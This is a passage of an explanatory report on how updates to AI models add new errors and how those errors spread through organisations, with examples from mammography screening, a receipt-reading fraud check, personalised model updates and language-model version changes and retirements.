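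It is hard to tell from the screening studies whether radiologists dismissed alarms too readily. PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that met the threshold for an alert, so they probably didn't dismiss the alerts without looking. MASAI's radiologists had instructions to recall women with scores in the highest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that the radiologists limited false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues leave open whether PRAIM's radiologists were right to reject the alerts or missed cancers, and plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

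Alarms can become much more frequent without any change to the AI model. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* found that, in British screening data, an AI system recommended recalls about three times as often after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. An update to the model could have a similar effect if the hospital kept the old threshold.

In PRAIM, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. If an update tripled the number of alerts that didn't lead to a diagnosis, without missing any more cancers, the figure would fall to about one in 31. If radiologists then accepted only half as many of the correct alerts, they would miss 102 of the 204 cancers diagnosed after alerts, even though the model had flagged all 204.

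A hospital can reduce the number of alarms by adjusting the threshold. In the British data, this lowered the AI's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when researchers tried it at 12 screening sites. But a new threshold restores only the number of alarms, so the updated version may still flag different women than the previous version did.

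## When others build on the model's output

If a radiologist dismisses a false alarm, the error goes no further. But in many organisations, other people and programs use a model's output in their own work, and how far a new error spreads depends on the form of interdependence between them.

### Three forms of interdependence

In 1967, the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three ways that parts of an organisation depend on one another. In *Interdependence* (1987), Victor and Blackburn describe them as patterns in the flow of work. The call centre and assembly line examples in the table come from *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023).

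| Form | How the work flows | Example | Where one new error goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members work separately, and the organisation adds up their results | Workers in a call centre | It spoils one result and leaves the others alone |
| Sequential | One member's output is the next member's input | An assembly line | It passes to each later step until someone catches it |
| Reciprocal | Each member's output is also the other's input, so both adjust as they go | Two musicians playing a duet | It can travel in both directions and affect work that had no error in it |

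The hospital in the readmission example could have any of these arrangements. If twenty doctors each use the predictions for their own patients, a new error harms one patient and worsens the hospital's results by one case. If a doctor's decision goes to an office that books home visits, transport and equipment, one wrong prediction wastes all those bookings.

The dependence runs both ways if the hospital also adjusts the model's threshold to the number of free places in the support programme. Suppose the programme has 100 places and the model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom need one. An update then flags another 20 who don't. Staff raise the threshold until only 100 patients are flagged. If this removes both groups in proportion to their size, about 13 people who need the programme lose their places, even though the updated model assessed them as well as the old one did.

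Real work often mixes the forms. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which applies Thompson's scheme to tests of AI systems, labels each task by the most demanding form it contains.

### A text-recognition model and a list of fake names

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate sequential interdependence with a finance department that looks for fraudulent receipts. A text-recognition model turns each receipt into text, and a program compares the company name with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" with two zeros, or "Nlke" with a small L in place of the i. The department wrote the list by hand and tuned it to the original model.

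The developer then retrains the model on a larger collection of characters. The people who labelled them worked in a hurry and often confused 0 with o and l with i. The updated model reads most text better, but it reads "G00gle" as "Google", which isn't on the list, so the fraudulent receipt gets through.

To estimate the damage, the researchers trained a small image classifier on 4,960 pictures of letters and digits, then retrained it on 24,800 pictures after adding 25% label noise to the characters that people confuse. Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. The compatibility score was 0.89 and the error compatibility was 0.71. Together these figures imply that the update introduced errors on about 7% of all characters and corrected errors on about 20%. Someone who used the model to read ordinary text would probably welcome an update that corrected almost three errors for each one it added.

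But the three characters in this table, about 5% of the 62, account for 48% of the new errors.

| Character | Old accuracy | Updated accuracy | Share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 89% | 10% | 19% |
| Small L | 77% | 17% | 16% |
| Capital Z | 79% | 21% | 13% |

The researchers had not tampered with the labels for Z, so a developer who tested only the characters with doubtful labels would have missed that loss.

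They then calculated how often the list would fail to catch a fake name, on the assumption that one misread character is enough:

chance of missing a name = 1 − (accuracy on first character × accuracy on second character × …)

| Fake name | Missed with the old model | Missed with the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nlke | 55% | 86.4% |
| G00gle | 85.3% | 99.0% |
| ZUP (for 7up) | 49% | 84.6% |

These figures are calculated from the model's accuracy on single characters. Nobody ran receipts through the system, and the formula assumes that the model misreads each character independently. The figure for "G00gle" looks slightly too low, because the updated accuracies for 0 and l alone imply that the list would miss more than 99.8% of such receipts. The old model was so weak that the list would already have missed about half the fakes or more. Srivastava and colleagues expect the same problem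 with better models, though the percentages would differ.

The department could fix some of this by changing its list. If the updated model usually read the Z in "ZUP" as a 2, the department could add "2UP". But it can't add "Google" without flagging every genuine Google receipt. The difference between the fake name and the real one disappears before the text is checked against the list, so only someone who looks at the receipt can find it.

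An update can also cause this problem without bad labels. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a text-recognition model might use the likelihood of different words to improve its guesses. It would then read "G00gle" as "Google" because "Google" is far more common. This would help the model read smudged text but make the list ineffective.

### One model, many users

An update reaches everyone who uses the model, but each user has learned something different about the old version. The same update can therefore help some users and harm others, as it did with the two doctors described earlier, who followed the model equally often.

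*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that classifies skin moles. An update raises its accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% for moles on the face, which are one doctor's speciality.

They tried fitting each update to a single user. Their method extends the penalty for new errors so that a developer can give extra weight to cases from that user's own history:

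loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on all cases + loss on the user's cases) + λ × (loss on all cases the old model got right + loss on the user's cases the old model got right)

The developer can switch each of the four terms on or off. The researchers tested eight combinations that included the user's own cases and chose the one that worked best for each user on data they had set aside. They compared it with an update using only the general penalty, and measured how much accuracy each method kept across different levels of compatibility. The table shows the improvement from fitting the update to a user or group. The medians come from the paper's individual results.

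| What the model predicts | Users or groups | Average reported | Median | Range | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' answers (ASSISTments) | 10 students | 22.7% | 9.6% | −5.6% to +307.3% | 3 |
| Students' answers (edNet) | 10 students | 21.3% | 4.0% | −12.1% to +80.1% | 3 |
| Income | 6 groups | 12.7% | 13.0% | +3.9% to +60.5% | 0 |
| Reoffending | 4 groups | 4.7% | 4.0% | +0.7% to +10.6% | 0 |

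The plain means of the individual students' results are 42% and 14%, which differ from the reported averages. The median is modest, and it is a better guide to what a typical user could expect. Fitting is also risky when a user's history is short. For one student with only 193 recorded answers, training on those answers alone made the result 156% worse than the general method.

The "users" in this study were students whose answers the model predicted, or groups such as husbands and wives in the income data. None of them received advice from the model, so although the results show that a developer can sometimes protect one person's cases with less loss of accuracy, they don't show that anyone would make better decisions.

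Fitted updates could also create a new problem for people who work together. Two doctors with different versions of the model might get different predictions for the same patient, and a nurse who receives work from both would have to learn the errors of two models.

Experiments on human-AI teams have largely overlooked people who use the same model separately. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) found no experiments with pooled interdependence in its review, probably because researchers who study teams choose tasks in which members interact.

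### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose 100 doctors each see one patient of a certain kind every day and misjudge such patients 10% of the time, independently of one another. They will make about 10 mistakes on a typical day and rarely more than 16. If they all follow the same model and an update makes it fail on this kind of patient, they will make 100 mistakes a day.

Across many kinds of patient, the model might still make no more mistakes than the doctors would, but its mistakes cluster, and the same people suffer from them repeatedly. A second opinion doesn't protect a patient if the second doctor follows the same model. A support programme that could handle 10 unnecessary referrals a day may not cope with 100.

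One advantage of shared errors is that people can find them faster if they share what they learn. The doctor in an earlier example, who learned outcomes after 30 days, followed about 4.4 new errors before she knew of three and changed her behaviour. Fifty such doctors, each learning alone, would follow about 220. If they reported outcomes to one another, the first three errors would occur in little more than a day, and the doctors would follow about 81 errors before they changed, nearly all while waiting for the outcomes. The developer could then withdraw the update for everyone at once, whereas no single action would correct the separate misjudgements of 50 people.

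### When a language model changes version

Many people and companies now build on language models that a provider controls. They write prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, and programs that use its answers. When the provider changes the model, these prompts and programs have to work with a version they were never tested with.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because the new model takes literally the instructions that earlier models interpreted loosely or partly skipped. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises users to reread their standing instructions, since the model may now follow a phrase such as "be brief" more precisely. The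 improvement causes the mismatch, as it does with the text-recognition model that corrects unlikely words.

Testers at Every, a technology publication, expected prompts tuned on version 4.6 to give disappointing results at first with the newer model. They counted four such changes in the behaviour of Claude models in about a year, but they were reporting impressions rather than measurements. Anthropic's warning is better evidence that the behaviour changed, though it gives no figures for the number of prompts that failed or the resulting losses.

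*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured such losses across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models became worse at meeting a requirement in 22.9% of cases. Losses of more than 20% were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't state the requirement. After one small update to GPT-4o, answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A user who had always received skimmable answers would have had no reason to ask for them.

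The same update can also help one prompt and harm another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared two prompts for having language models grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. One asked for the grade directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a set of questions, and a program worked out the grade from those ratings. The table shows how often the grades matched human grades on one of the paper's two datasets.

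| Update | Direct grading | Grading by questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

With direct grading, the Gemini update in the table improved the average but made 5.7% of the previously correct grades wrong. Chance probably explains little of the change for Gemini models, since the overall match rate barely moved when the researchers repeated their tests on a related series.

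Researchers use grades like these to compare search engines, so a new error in the grades can alter conclusions about search engines that haven't changed. Yu and colleagues cite a similar case. Pozzobon and colleagues found that updates to a commercial service that scores offensive language changed the ranking of the models it had been used to evaluate.

Users can't always avoid an update by keeping the old version, because providers eventually shut it down. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products that use language models. Roughly every 12 months, the company has to find a new model for every product built on one that its provider is retiring.

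Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, used public records of code changes on GitHub to examine how programmers responded to such shutdowns. An estimated 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, but this overstates the damage because only 40% of these late moves were repairs to a working product. Most of the others were planned changes or tidying. The share of late moves was 13% for an OpenAI service whose users had a year's notice and 89% for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice. However, the OpenAI service also took more work to replace, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

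In the week after each of three Claude models shut down, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in an average week before the shutdown. This is the clearest sign in these studies that many users had the same problem at once, but the cause was a missing model rather than new errors.

Replacing a model took more work when people had built more around it. Programs that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, those that used the model with tools or as an agent needed 63, and those that used a version trained for the task needed 693. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes mentioned tests that could reveal new errors in the replacement. Kim's study measured the work needed to restore a service, while the other two measured how much the models' answers got worse. None measured whether people who used those answers made worse decisions.

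### Errors caught further along

Tighter interdependence may not always make updates riskier. A similar question arises about conflict between groups, which Thompson expected to rise with their interdependence. Victor and Blackburn dispute this with the example of a sales manager and a credit manager who must both approve orders. The two depend on each other equally for every order, but they clash only when the customer's credit is doubtful, because they want the same outcome when the customer is reliable.

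Interdependence affects updates in a similar way, because corrected errors travel along the same paths as new ones. A better reading of a receipt helps every later step that uses it. And each later step is also a chance to catch a mistake:

harm from one new error = chance that nobody catches it × number of decisions that depend on it

Suppose a person working alone catches 20% of a model's new errors, and each uncaught error leads to one wrong decision. Each new error then causes 0.8 wrong decisions on average. In a chain where three people each catch 40% of the errors that reach them, about 22% get through. If each of those leads to five wrong decisions, the average rises to 1.08, but if each leads to two, it falls to 0.43. A longer chain is therefore safer only if the added checking cuts uncaught errors by a larger factor than the number of wrong decisions per uncaught error grows.

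These invented figures depend on the three people catching different errors, which is more likely if they see something besides the model's output, such as the original receipt or the patient. The list of fake names adds a step but no protection, because its only input is the text the model has already misread.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, distinguish between help that a team member needs to do a task and help that only improves the result, such as a warning from a colleague. In their example, a robot that can't always recognise a coffee mug is more reliable when a person helps it. In the readmission example, a nurse who visits a patient at home might see that the patient doesn't need the programme and ring the doctor, who can give the place to someone else. The call makes the work more interdependent and the new error less harmful. The argument comes from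 robot design, and they did not test it with an update.

Later steps can also hide an error. In about 8% of the genuine moves that Kim's coders examined, the program had kept running after a model's shutdown and substituted something else for the missing answer. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every picture. A program that stopped with an error message would have been easier to repair.

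An organisation can find some of these problems beforehand by testing the whole chain rather than the model alone. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio ran its own tasks on a new model version, rewrote the prompts that failed and repeated the tests until everything passed. Tursio's first change of model had taken a couple of months, and this method cut that to a couple of weeks. The finance department could similarly run a year of old receipts through both versions of the text-recognition model and examine every receipt that the list flags with one version but not the other. That would take far less work than checking each character, and would show which fakes the department would stop catching after the update.
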